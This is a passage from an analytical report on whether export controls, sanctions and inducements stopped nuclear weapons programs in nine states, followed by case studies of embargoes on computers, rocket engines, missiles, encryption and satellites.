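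No public evidence shows that Iran has decided to build a nuclear weapon. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the country's Supreme National Security Council, said at the end of October that leaders were debating the question and that "no new decision has been made yet". The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, says that President Masoud Pezeshkian still supports a peaceful program while a growing number of clerics and officials want a bomb. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes a similar debate about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American intelligence considers Mojtaba Khamenei more willing to seek nuclear weapons than his father was, according to ANI's *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear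 arms*. Iran's leaders may also be talking publicly about a bomb to gain leverage in negotiations, and they would probably keep a real decision secret.

The attacks made it harder for Iran to build a bomb and gave it more reason to want one. Ali Shamkhani, a former defense minister, said in October 2025 that he would support building the bomb if he could return to the 1990s, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*. Mohammad Ali Shabani, an Iran analyst quoted in the Jerusalem Post article, says Ali Khamenei's ambiguity meant Iranians had "paid for a bomb they didn't have". The case against building one is also about security rather than money. Kourosh Ahmadi, a former Iranian diplomat, warns that Iran would be more likely to be attacked while building the weapon, much as Bas and Coe's model implies.

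### Why cost did not end the programs

The table compares rough yearly costs as shares of national income. The years differ, and every figure carries the uncertainties already described.

| State | The program itself | Losses from penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.3% (2019) | 1.5% (from 1990) |
| North Korea | 2% (2019) | 5% (2018) |
| Iraq | 2%, if Hamza is right (1981–1991) | Almost none before August 1990 |
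| Iran | Unknown, probably much less than the losses | 10% (2012–2015) |

The programs with cost estimates each took no more than about 2 percent of national income. Even if export controls had doubled that, each government could have paid, and all of them were spending more than that on conventional forces. Penalties could have hurt more, but they were weak or absent when they could have had the most effect. Pakistan had a waiver for most of the 1980s, Iraq faced little pressure because it was useful against Iran, and North Korea faced the toughest sanctions only after it had the bomb. Iran was the exception, because it came under heavy penalties while it had no weapon and accepted limits in return for relief.

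All four governments had also fought a major war against an enemy they still feared, and none had an ally it trusted to protect it. These conditions made *V* high whether or not the governments persisted, so all four meet the test of a determined state. However, Iran's halt in 2003 shows that a state determined to enrich uranium may not be determined to build a bomb. Because these four cases were selected for having continued, they cannot show how often similar states give up.

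Denial delayed Iraq the most because it helped push the country toward calutrons, and the delay proved decisive because war came before Iraq had built a bomb. Denial delayed Pakistan's plutonium program by about two decades, but its first bomb by a few years at most. Iran probably lost several years in the 1990s when Russia and China canceled their sales, and some more time to sabotage. Denial delayed North Korea's plutonium program very little because the program used a public design and local uranium. An eight-year freeze did hold the program back, but the United States had to bargain for it.

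## Nuclear programs that were given up

South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, South Africa and Sweden all worked toward nuclear weapons and then stopped. South Africa had already built six bombs. Each government had a real choice about whether to continue, because its program, unlike Iraq's, was not destroyed by a foreign army.

Once a program is under way, only its remaining cost counts in the decision rule, and export controls mainly affect that cost. A useful test of how much the controls contributed to ending a program is whether higher equipment prices alone would have ended it.

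Taiwan and Sweden were only exploring the option of building nuclear weapons, so Hymans leaves them off his list. They are weaker tests than the other three because a government can give up an option more easily than a project it has committed to.

### South Korea

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, wanted a bomb because he doubted that American protection would last. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. The fall of South Vietnam in April 1975 may well have hardened Park's resolve, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American documents. Park reportedly told Korean journalists that he had ordered his scientists to build bombs by 1977.

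The program, called Project 890, depended on a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korea signed the contract in April 1975. An American official calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the kind dropped on Nagasaki.

Washington began by threatening South Korea's civilian nuclear program. In July 1975, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* (Lodal and Elliott, 1975), a White House staff memo, proposed warning Seoul that it could lose an American loan over the French reprocessing plant. South Korea refused to cancel the plant. In November, *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, proposed threatening to withdraw $249 million in credits for a power reactor. Habib and Lord advised against threatening the alliance itself at that stage, although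 they suspected that Seoul thought the United States was bluffing. A month later, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a State Department cable to the embassy in Seoul, added an offer to discuss helping South Korea make its own reactor fuel, preferably after Seoul had promised to drop the French plant.

Korean archives suggest that France's conduct mattered as much as American threats in South Korea's decision to cancel the contract. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, find that Seoul resisted for more than a year while the French deal still looked viable, and used the time to bargain for compensation. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted American help with missiles and an advanced computer, so he had his own reasons to cooperate with Washington. In December 1975 the French contractor told a Korean official that Giscard was withholding his approval,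 and South Korea canceled the contract for the plant in January 1976.

Of the five cases, South Korea's is the best evidence that withholding technology helped end a program. But France refused to deliver the reprocessing plant; it did not raise the price. A French official had told the Americans that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". South Korea had about $5 billion invested in power reactors by 1978 and could have paid several times the French price.

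Park did not suspend Project 890 until December 1976, eleven months after losing the plant. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a 1978 CIA report that gives several reasons for the suspension. American officials had by then told Park's ministers that the program threatened the alliance. The weapons agency had also performed badly. Its warhead group of about fifty people "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence", according to the CIA. South Korea also had no immediate need for a bomb.

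Hayes and Moon give most weight to reassurance. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border, and the United States responded with warships and daily practice bombing runs, a larger show of force than Park had expected. His government's interest in a bomb revived when American protection weakened again. In January 1977 President Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and a division of troops from South Korea. South Korean officials and newspapers began discussing a national bomb, and engineers resumed work on a long-range missile that September, although the CIA found no sign of warhead design. Carter dropped the withdrawal in 1979. Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, scrapped what remained of the program in 1981 because he wanted the Reagan administration's support for his new dictatorship.

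A higher price for equipment would probably not have ended South Korea's nuclear weapons program. Refusing to sell the plant at any price took away the program's quickest route to plutonium, and the delay mattered because South Korea's other reasons for wanting a bomb could still change.

### Taiwan

Taiwan had faced a nuclear-armed enemy since China's first test in 1964. In 1967 its military proposed buying a reactor and a plutonium plant for about $140 million. President Chiang Kai-shek shelved the plan after the physicist Wu Ta-you advised him that it greatly underestimated the expense. The military then went ahead with a smaller plan that used a Canadian research reactor, so the high cost changed the program but did not end it.

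American intelligence analysts estimated in 1972 that this reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. They judged that Taiwan wanted to be able to make and test a device, but would hesitate to do so for fear of losing American support. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes their estimate and documents on what followed. Taiwan approached Belgian and French companies about a plutonium plant, and the United States objected. American officials confronted Taiwan about suspicious work in 1976, 1977 and 1978, sent inspection teams, and made it redirect its nuclear research toward electricity. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that they were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

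Taiwan tolerated American inspections because it relied on American arms and protection. By the mid-1980s the United States was also buying nearly half of Taiwan's exports, and American-designed reactors, running on fuel the United States controlled, supplied about half of Taiwan's electricity. India had the same model of Canadian reactor as Taiwan, but the United States could not make India change course, as Burr points out, whereas it could send inspectors into Taiwan's laboratories.

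The United States recognized the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defense treaty with Taiwan a year later. During the 1980s, Taiwanese scientists broke Taiwan's earlier pledges by building a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive fuel. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, presumably too quickly for China or the United States to stop it.

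Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, had been informing the CIA about the program. In January 1988 the United States secretly took him out of the country. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. American officials then insisted that it dismantle the hot cell and close the reactor, and Taiwan also handed over its heavy water.

Losing the reactor finally closed off this route, but Washington could demand that Taiwan give it up only because Taiwan depended so heavily on the United States. The aftermath of the 1967 plan suggests that more expensive equipment would not have had the same effect.

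Threatening to withdraw protection from an ally raises the penalty for building a bomb, but carrying out the threat would also give the ally more reason to want one. The United States withdrew troops from South Korea and broke with Taiwan for reasons other than their nuclear programs, and afterward officials in both countries remained interested in nuclear weapons or became more so. The threat is therefore most useful while the protector can still avoid carrying it out.

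### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi reportedly tried to buy a finished bomb from China in 1970, soon after he took power. China refused, and Libya spent the next three decades looking for other suppliers. The Soviet Union sold it a research reactor, but Libya never obtained a plant that could make bomb material. In the late 1990s it turned to Abdul Qadeer Khan's network and later ordered equipment for 10,000 centrifuges. By 2003 it had assembled only a few small test groups of centrifuges and had not enriched any uranium. Khan's network also supplied a bomb design, but Libya lacked people who could properly evaluate it.

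Export controls contributed to these poor results by pushing Libya toward a black-market supplier, but they did not make the program unaffordable. Common estimates put Libya's payments to that supplier at around $100 million, while the country earned more than $10 billion a year from oil. Doubling the price would have cost Libya about 1 percent of one year's oil income. Montgomery suggests that a deal was possible partly because Libya had so little to give up.

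Sanctions cost Libya far more than its nuclear program did. The United States stopped buying Libyan oil in 1982 and cut off almost all trade in 1986. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya would not hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya's government later put its losses from the UN sanctions at more than $30 billion. It had strong reason to exaggerate, but even a tenth of that would be thirty times what it paid Khan.

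These sanctions were mainly about terrorism, so at first Libya could not escape them by giving up its centrifuges. In 1999, it surrendered the two Lockerbie suspects and the UN suspended its sanctions. Libyan officials offered to discuss their chemical weapons in secret talks that year, but the Clinton administration wanted to settle Lockerbie first. When negotiations resumed in 2003, the United States made lifting its own sanctions conditional on Libya giving up its unconventional weapons.

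Supporters of the Iraq war credit the invasion with changing Gaddafi's mind. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the war began, so fear may well have contributed. Martin Indyk, who had taken part in the earlier talks, argued that Libya had been looking for a way out of isolation for years. The 1999 offer supports Indyk's general point, but it concerned chemical weapons, and Libya placed its big centrifuge order afterward. Gaddafi may have wanted both better relations with the West and a nuclear program until he had to choose.

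The seizure of centrifuge parts aboard the *BBC China* in October 2003 came after the new talks had started, so it cannot have caused them. But it made denial much harder, and Libya soon let American and British experts see its sites. Gaddafi renounced the program in December. Higher equipment prices alone would hardly have mattered to him, but after thirty years without a working plant, he had little to lose by conceding the program.

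### South Africa

South Africa's white-minority government began building bombs in the 1970s, when it feared attack by Soviet-backed forces and expected little help from the West. Cuba eventually had around 50,000 troops in Angola. South African planners hoped that if the country came under serious threat, revealing the bomb would frighten Western governments into intervening.

The United States stopped sending fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the mid-1970s and later withheld fuel for its first nuclear power station. South Africa enriched its own fuel for the research reactor and bought what the power station needed through European brokers. The cutoffs added trouble and expense, but South Africa still finished its first bomb and built more during the 1980s.

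President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear bombs dismantled soon after he took office in September 1989, when the country had already paid for them. De Klerk later said that the whole program had cost less than 800 million rand, which is under a tenth of the 1989 defense budget, without adjusting for inflation. A higher equipment price at that point could not have prevented the bombs from being built and would have had little effect on the cost of keeping them.

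South Africa's security had improved greatly. In December 1988, South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that Cuban troops would withdraw and that Namibia, which South Africa controlled, would become independent. The Soviet threat was fading too. De Klerk also meant to negotiate an end to apartheid and restore the country's foreign ties, and a secret arsenal would have been an obstacle. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993.

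Some scholars suspect that de Klerk's government also wanted to keep South Africa's nuclear weapons from a future Black-majority government. Historians cannot settle this from the archives, because officials destroyed most of the program's policy records before de Klerk made the program public. They rely heavily on what participants said later, and the participants had reason to prefer the more flattering explanation.

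International pressure played some part in South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons, mostly through its effect on apartheid. Trade sanctions and a cutoff of foreign bank lending in 1985 made isolation expensive, which strengthened the case for political reform. But the timing of the decision fits the end of the regional war and the change of president much better than any change in the cost of bombs.

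### Sweden

Swedish military scientists began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the 1950s the armed forces wanted them as a defense against a Soviet invasion. Sweden had uranium, good engineers and a plan for natural-uranium reactors that would produce electricity and could also supply plutonium. The historian Thomas Jonter, drawing on extensive work in Swedish archives, documents a serious technical effort. If the government had given the order in the mid-1960s, Sweden could probably have built a bomb within several years.

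The government never gave that order. The ruling Social Democrats were deeply divided, and from the late 1950s they officially permitted only research on protection against nuclear attack. Scientists stretched that permission to cover much of what they needed to know about weapons. Support among senior officers weakened in the 1960s, and in 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and closed down what remained of the program. Montgomery lists Sweden among the states that explored nuclear weapons but lacked a clear motive to go further.

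Cost mattered more in Sweden than in the other four cases. A nuclear arsenal would have had to compete with conventional forces for money, and air force officers in particular worried about losing the new aircraft they wanted. Sweden was not in desperate danger, and although it was neutral, its leaders had reason to expect American help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden probably valued a bomb at most slightly more than its price, so more expensive equipment alone might have ended the program even sooner.

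The United States also influenced Sweden by making peaceful nuclear power cheaper. From the mid-1950s it offered civilian reactor technology and enriched fuel on attractive terms, provided that Sweden used them peacefully. Swedish power companies came to prefer American-style reactors to the country's own natural-uranium design, which had been the planned source of plutonium. Party politics and weak demand would probably have stopped the bomb anyway, but the American offer made it harder to justify keeping the weapons option open as a by-product of generating electricity.

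### Research on nuclear reversal

Researchers call a government's decision to slow or stop a nuclear weapons program "nuclear reversal". Ariel Levite helped establish the subject with a 2002 article in *International Security*. He stressed that many governments reverse gradually and keep some ability to resume work on a bomb, a strategy he called hedging. Taiwan in the 1980s is a good example.

*The Right Tool for the Job*, by Ariel Petrovics, is the most direct statistical test of what causes nuclear reversal. Petrovics combines 14 datasets covering 1945 to 2012 and records, for each weapons-seeking state in each year, whether it faced sanctions, military threats or attacks, and whether it received aid, diplomatic recognition, defense agreements or civilian nuclear cooperation. She then checks whether the state expanded or cut back its enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year.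 A cutback can mean closing a plant or reducing its scale.

*Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, an earlier set of slides by Petrovics, recommends reducing demand rather than capability. The table gives the main results from both versions. A figure of 2 means the policy doubled the odds of that response. The paper's figures come from its published coefficients.

| Policy | Cutback (slides) | Expansion (slides) | Cutback (paper) | Expansion (paper) |
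|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.3, not significant | 1.1, not significant |
| Use of force | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation | 6.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.2, not significant |

Petrovics argues that cooperation works because it makes a state feel safer, while coercion makes it feel threatened and want a bomb more. This explanation fits cases such as South Korea, where reassurance helped. But Petrovics does not measure how much governments want the bomb, and instead infers it from the policies that precede changes in their plants. She also does not measure export controls separately from other policies, so she compares demand and capability only indirectly.

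The paper counts 77 cutbacks in its basic comparison, but its appendix lists only 45 by countries other than the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, so at least 32 must have come from those five. They had large arsenals, often closed old or surplus plants, and signed many nuclear cooperation agreements, so some of the apparent effect of cooperation may just reflect what big nuclear powers do. In the slides, which leave out the five powers, cooperation raises the odds of expansion almost as much as the odds of a cutback.

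Closing a plant is also different from ending a weapons program. South Korea's most important step was to cancel a plant that had not been built, which might not appear in such data. The results are a good reason to doubt that sanctions reliably make states cut back, but they are much weaker evidence that reducing demand works better than denying equipment.

Rupal Mehta's work gives coercion a larger role. The chapter *Theory of Nuclear Reversal* argues that outside governments do best when they combine rewards and punishments with the possibility of military force, and that a change of leader can affect how well this works. Libya in 2003 fits nearly all of this, and South Korea fits the part about combining rewards with punishments. The approach can also fail. Mehta (2020) describes how the United States persuaded India to suspend its effort for a time, but India became a full nuclear power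 in 1998.

Counts of successful sanctions vary with what researchers include. Bekaj (2025), in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, finds that only Libya and South Africa voluntarily gave up their programs after facing major nuclear-related sanctions, and estimates that sanctions alone succeed 20 to 30 percent of the time. This may overstate the effect of sanctions, because the toughest ones against Libya and South Africa concerned terrorism and apartheid. It may also understate the effect, because South Korea and Taiwan gave in to threats before Washington had to impose the full penalties. Miller's work on dependent states describes this selection effect.

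### Comparing the nine programs

The table compares these five programs with the four that continued. The ratings are rough judgments about the period when each government made its main decision. "Dependence" means dependence on the United States, which applied most of the pressure in all nine cases.

| State | Threat | Dependence | Technical capacity | Denial | Inducements offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
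| Pakistan | High | Moderate, but mutual | Low to moderate | Strong but leaky | Aid and aircraft | Arsenal |
| North Korea | High | Very low | Moderate | Weak for plutonium, stronger for centrifuges | Fuel oil and reactors | Arsenal |
| Iraq | High | Low | Moderate | Moderate and leaky | Almost none | War and inspections ended it |
| Iran | High | Very low | Moderate, later high | Strong but leaky | Sanctions relief | Continued enrichment, no known decision to build |
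| South Korea | High | Very high | Moderate | Strong once France withheld the plant | Protection and civilian nuclear help | Gave up |
| Taiwan | High | Very high | Moderate to high | Strong | Protection and civilian nuclear help | Gave up |
| Libya | Low to moderate | Low | Very low | Strong but leaky | Sanctions relief and normal relations | Gave up |
| South Africa | High, then falling sharply | Low to moderate | High | Strong but leaky | An end to isolation, mainly for ending apartheid | Dismantled six bombs |
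| Sweden | Moderate | Moderate | High | Light | Cheap reactor technology and informal protection | Stopped at exploration |

Neither the severity of denial nor technical capacity distinguishes the states that got the bomb from those that gave up. Pakistan and Libya bought from the same network and faced many of the same controls, but Pakistan got the bomb and Libya gave up. Sweden faced the lightest denial of all and stopped without ever deciding to build a bomb. The states that gave up include the least technically capable on the list and two of the most capable.

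Without knowing the terms of an inducement, it is hard to predict whether it will persuade a state to give up its nuclear program. Pakistan kept its American aid for most of the 1980s without stopping its program, while Libya had to give up its program before it got most of what it wanted.

Threat and dependence together separate the groups fairly well. South Korea and Taiwan feared serious enemies, as the four persistent states did, but they depended too heavily on the United States to risk losing its support. Libya, Sweden and, by 1989, South Africa faced less pressing threats. Pakistan fits this pattern least well because it depended on American help, although the United States needed Pakistan just as much during the Afghan war.

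Nine cases can't prove that this combination caused the outcomes. If coin tosses had filled the five explanatory columns with "high" and "low", the chance that some column, or some combination of entries in two columns, would still sort the nine states perfectly is up to 7 percent. That is low enough to take the pattern seriously, but anyone filling in the table already knows which states gave up their programs, and may rate a threat as "falling" partly because the program ended. The cases are also famous and were chosen to include both outcomes, so they aren't evidence of how common either outcome is.

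Changes within a single country offer better evidence because geography, history and much of the technology stay the same. South Korea's interest in a bomb rose when American troops were leaving and fell when the alliance looked stronger, while the controls on plutonium plants remained in place. South Africa kept its bombs through a decade of embargoes and dismantled them within about two years of the agreement on Cuban withdrawal. These comparisons are still imperfect because both countries also got new leaders around the time their programs ended.

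## Embargoes on missiles, rockets and computers

Hardly anyone needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium for civilian work, so suppliers can watch nearly every buyer. Computers, machine tools and rocket parts have thousands of legitimate customers, and an embargoed state can order them through a front company that looks like one of them. The country imposing the embargo also loses civilian sales, so its companies and allies press for exceptions. Civilian customers can also help pay for a domestic replacement, because a state that develops its own computer can sell it to banks and universities.

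Civilian goods improve quickly, so any fixed limit on exports goes out of date. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, they will take eight years to reach a limit set at 16 times their present speed. In 1999 an Apple advertisement showed a desktop Macintosh surrounded by tanks, because the machine was fast enough to fall under American supercomputer controls. In *H200*, James Lewis lists this episode among the failures of export controls and adds that buyers could get around the limits by combining slower chips.

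### CoCom and the Soviet computer lag

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc ran from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated it through an informal body in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and dual-use (civilian and military) goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own export licenses. A member needed an exception to sell a listed item to the bloc, and any other member could veto it.

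The Soviet Union still acquired a lot of embargoed technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that by the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology. Western companies also sold the Soviets embargoed goods. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied computer-controlled milling machines that helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused to sell until it learned that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

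Soviet computers nevertheless stayed far behind American ones. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the gap by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent products.

| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
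| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

The agency thought accounting for quality and output would add several years to these figures. Soviet planners hoped to make 1,000 of their main minicomputers a year by 1982. The American company whose designs they mostly copied had installed nearly 100,000 of its own machines by the end of 1981.

The CIA listed nine causes of the Soviet lag in computing, including production quotas, secrecy between institutes, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information, but it did not list the embargo. In one case, access to foreign technology achieved little by itself. The Soviets bought a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a type that resists radiation, from a Japanese company that stopped making it the year it handed over the plant. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its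 first 18 months because Soviet metals were so poor.

Copying also imposed a minimum lag, because a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out how an American microprocessor was built, and then had to manufacture it while the Americans moved on to newer designs. The main Soviet mainframes followed IBM designs. An earlier CIA report put Soviet general-purpose computers about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, and the gap was much the same a decade later.

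Military programs suffered less than the rest of the economy. The Soviets had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few. They put three computers on each long-range missile, where the Americans used one, and no test flight failed because of the computers. In a 1986 study, the CIA judged the best Soviet scientific computers to be at least 20 times slower than Western ones and about ten years behind. These figures are consistent, since speeds that double every two years take almost nine years to increase 20-fold. Weapons designers made up for slow computers by running more tests, using larger teams, spending more time and money, and accepting lower performance. This worked for the reentry vehicles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, but the shortage of computing power severely hindered progress in some other fields.

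### Lessons from CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for today's chip controls. Control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect. The target gets key technologies anyway. Controls also cause serious quarrels among allies, even when conditions for cooperation are good.

The history only partly supports the claim about growing lists. CoCom's members cut their lists in the 1950s, and Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that the embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it was narrow. In the 1970s the main problem was that thousands of exceptions a year loosened the controls. The claim better fits the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington wanted to restrict personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere.

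The United States and its allies did quarrel over sanctions. In the early 1980s, for example, Washington extended its sanctions to European firms supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the firms to ignore them. Allies now have more to lose, because China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade. But chip production is so concentrated that Washington needs fewer governments to agree.

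A defender of CoCom can reply that the embargo only had to keep the West ahead, not keep every machine out, and the West did stay ahead. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to cause the lag, and that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite it.

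The CIA's 1986 study estimated that unrestricted access to Western supercomputer technology might halve Soviet development time. If so, the embargo accounted for perhaps half the time the Soviets needed to develop supercomputers, and probably much less for ordinary computers. The Pentagon, using documents from a KGB source, thought that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. The CIA also put the lead in microprocessors at 4–6 years in 1985, but expected it to widen. Because the agencies disagreed about whether the lead was shrinking or growing, a precise number of years deserves little weight.

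I think the Soviet lag in computing was a modest success for CoCom as a policy of delay, but it is much weaker evidence of deterrence. The CIA suspected that the computer shortage had "negated, delayed, or reduced in capability" some Soviet systems, such as missile defenses, but it rarely had evidence about particular programs. Soviet computing could also keep improving even if the lag stayed the same. The agency expected the best Soviet institutes to reach the 1986 level of the top American laboratories within 10 to 15 years.

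### India's supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy an American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP, for weather forecasting. In the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987), a record of India's upper house of parliament, a minister explains that Washington would release the XMP-14 but not the XMP-24, which used identical processors and had more capacity. India's weather center got the XMP-14, although popular accounts say that the United States refused the sale.

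India started a national supercomputer project mainly because of delays in getting a Cray, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. It set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988, and C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* records that the centre delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that the project cost 370 million rupees and took 300 person-years of work, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees.

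C-DAC aimed for a peak speed above one billion calculations a second, roughly four times that of the smaller Cray and twice that of the larger. But PARAM reached its speed by linking many slow processors, which helps only if they can share the work. If 256 processors can share 95 percent of a program's work and one must do the rest, the program runs about 19 times as fast as on one processor (1 / (0.05 + 0.95/256)). Users had to rewrite their programs to get a larger speedup.

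Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* quotes an engineer who helped move the weather forecasters' programs to PARAM and found the results inexact and the performance unstable. He had since gone to work for Cray's owner, so he had reason to be critical, but the weather center was also reportedly planning to buy another Cray. C-DAC still sold 30 machines, four of them abroad, and Outlook India reported that Cray was cutting its prices to win India back. The home-made computer gave India bargaining power even where it could not fully replace a Cray.

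In 1998 C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, which could do 100 billion calculations a second, according to Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998). The fastest machines elsewhere had reached that speed about five years earlier. India has since built many more supercomputers, but *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), a study by Arindam Goswami for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, estimates that only about half of their content is Indian. PARAM itself used processors that C-DAC could buy on the open market, and India replaced the finished computer much faster than it could have replaced the chips.

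### The missile regime and India's rocket engine

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with changes, carry a warhead to another continent. In 1987 seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to coordinate their exports of such technology. It has 35 members. The strictest rules cover complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, as well as major parts such as engines and guidance systems. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. Members normally refuse to export these systems and parts, and never export the factories to make them. They decide case by case on other dual-use parts and materials. The regime is not a treaty and has no penalties of its own, but American law adds sanctions.

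India ran into these sanctions when it tried to buy a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. The exhaust leaves such an engine at about 4.4 kilometers a second, compared with about 2.9 for fuels that keep at room temperature. The change in a rocket's speed is

Δ*v* = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

After gaining 3 kilometers a second, a stage with the cryogenic engine has 51 percent of its starting mass left, compared with 36 percent for a stage with the ordinary engine. The extra mass can go into a heavier satellite.

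In 1991 India agreed to buy two rocket engines and the know-how to make more from Glavkosmos, the Soviet space export agency, reportedly for 2.35 billion rupees. The United States said the deal broke MTCR rules and in May 1992 imposed two-year sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency. Russia, which wanted American space business, dropped the know-how from the deal in 1993 and sold India finished engines instead. India began its own engine project in 1994. The engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014.

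The replacement took about 20 years, although India launched satellites with the Russian engines from 2001. Press reports say developing it cost about 3.4 billion rupees, some 45 percent more than the original deal but probably less than that deal after adjusting for inflation, so India lost far more time than money. Being denied the technology did not cause all of the delay. In 1994 police also arrested the head of the cryogenic project on spying charges that investigators later found to be false.

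The embargo delayed India's civilian rockets but had little effect on its missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils at −253°C, so a missile that used it could not be kept fueled and ready to launch for long. India's long-range missiles use solid fuel instead. In April 2012, India tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometers, nearly two years before its cryogenic engine first worked in flight.

### The Condor II missile

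Argentina's Condor II is stronger evidence that denial can work. In the 1980s the Argentine air force worked on a two-stage missile meant to carry about 500 kilograms up to 1,000 kilometers. Egypt was a partner, Iraq supplied much of the money, and European companies provided technology that none of the three countries could easily make. After 1987 the MTCR's members pressured those companies. In 1988 American agents arrested an Egyptian-born rocket scientist in California who was trying to ship missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt left the project the following year.

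Carlos Menem, who became Argentina's president in July 1989, halted the work in 1990, and his government announced its cancellation in 1991. Denial had left the missile unfinished and deprived Argentina of its partners' money. But prices in Argentina also rose more than thirtyfold in 1989, Menem wanted American support and loans, and his government was repairing relations with Britain, which had defeated Argentina in the Falklands in 1982. Higher costs contributed to the decision, but Argentina was also nearly bankrupt and had less and less use for the missile.

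Egypt and Iraq faced some of the same controls but did not give up ballistic missiles. Egypt worked with North Korea on Scuds, a simpler Soviet design. Iraq had already modified Scuds to fly about 600 kilometers with a lighter warhead, and it pursued its own version of Condor II until the 1991 war and UN inspectors ended that program. As with the nuclear programs, the only partner that gave up ballistic missiles was the one facing the least pressing threat.

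### Encryption and satellites

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The controls failed because encryption is mathematics, and programmers abroad could write it themselves or copy it at almost no cost. According to Lewis, foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the government lifted most of the restrictions around 2000.

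Export controls on satellites also led American allies to use substitutes. After the United States tightened its rules in the late 1990s, European manufacturers replaced American parts and advertised their satellites as free of American restrictions. Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Some of that fall may have had other causes, such as the collapse of the telecommunications boom.

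The possibility of being cut off can have a similar effect. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that fear of losing access to GPS, the American navigation system, drove Europe and China to build their own systems and Russia to revive one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Those governments also wanted industry and prestige, but the spending shows how much some states will pay for their own version of a service they already get free.

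### When domestic substitution succeeds

Under the framework in Goswami's study, denying a technology should work best when the controlling side has a strong hold on the supply chain and the cooperation of other suppliers, and the target has weak research ability and little access to other partners.

Goswami's framework considers sensible factors, but it does not predict much by itself. Goswami gives nuclear controls on India the highest rating for effectiveness, even though India built the bomb. The example of complete success is Iraq, where much of the success came from war and inspections. Goswami lists American chip controls on China under weak cooperation in one place and strong cooperation in another, and describes the numerical thresholds, such as control of 70 percent of world production, as illustrative.

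The framework leaves out how good the replacement has to be and whether that standard keeps rising. The cases in this table suggest that both matter a great deal.

| Denied technology | Time to a replacement | How the replacement compared |
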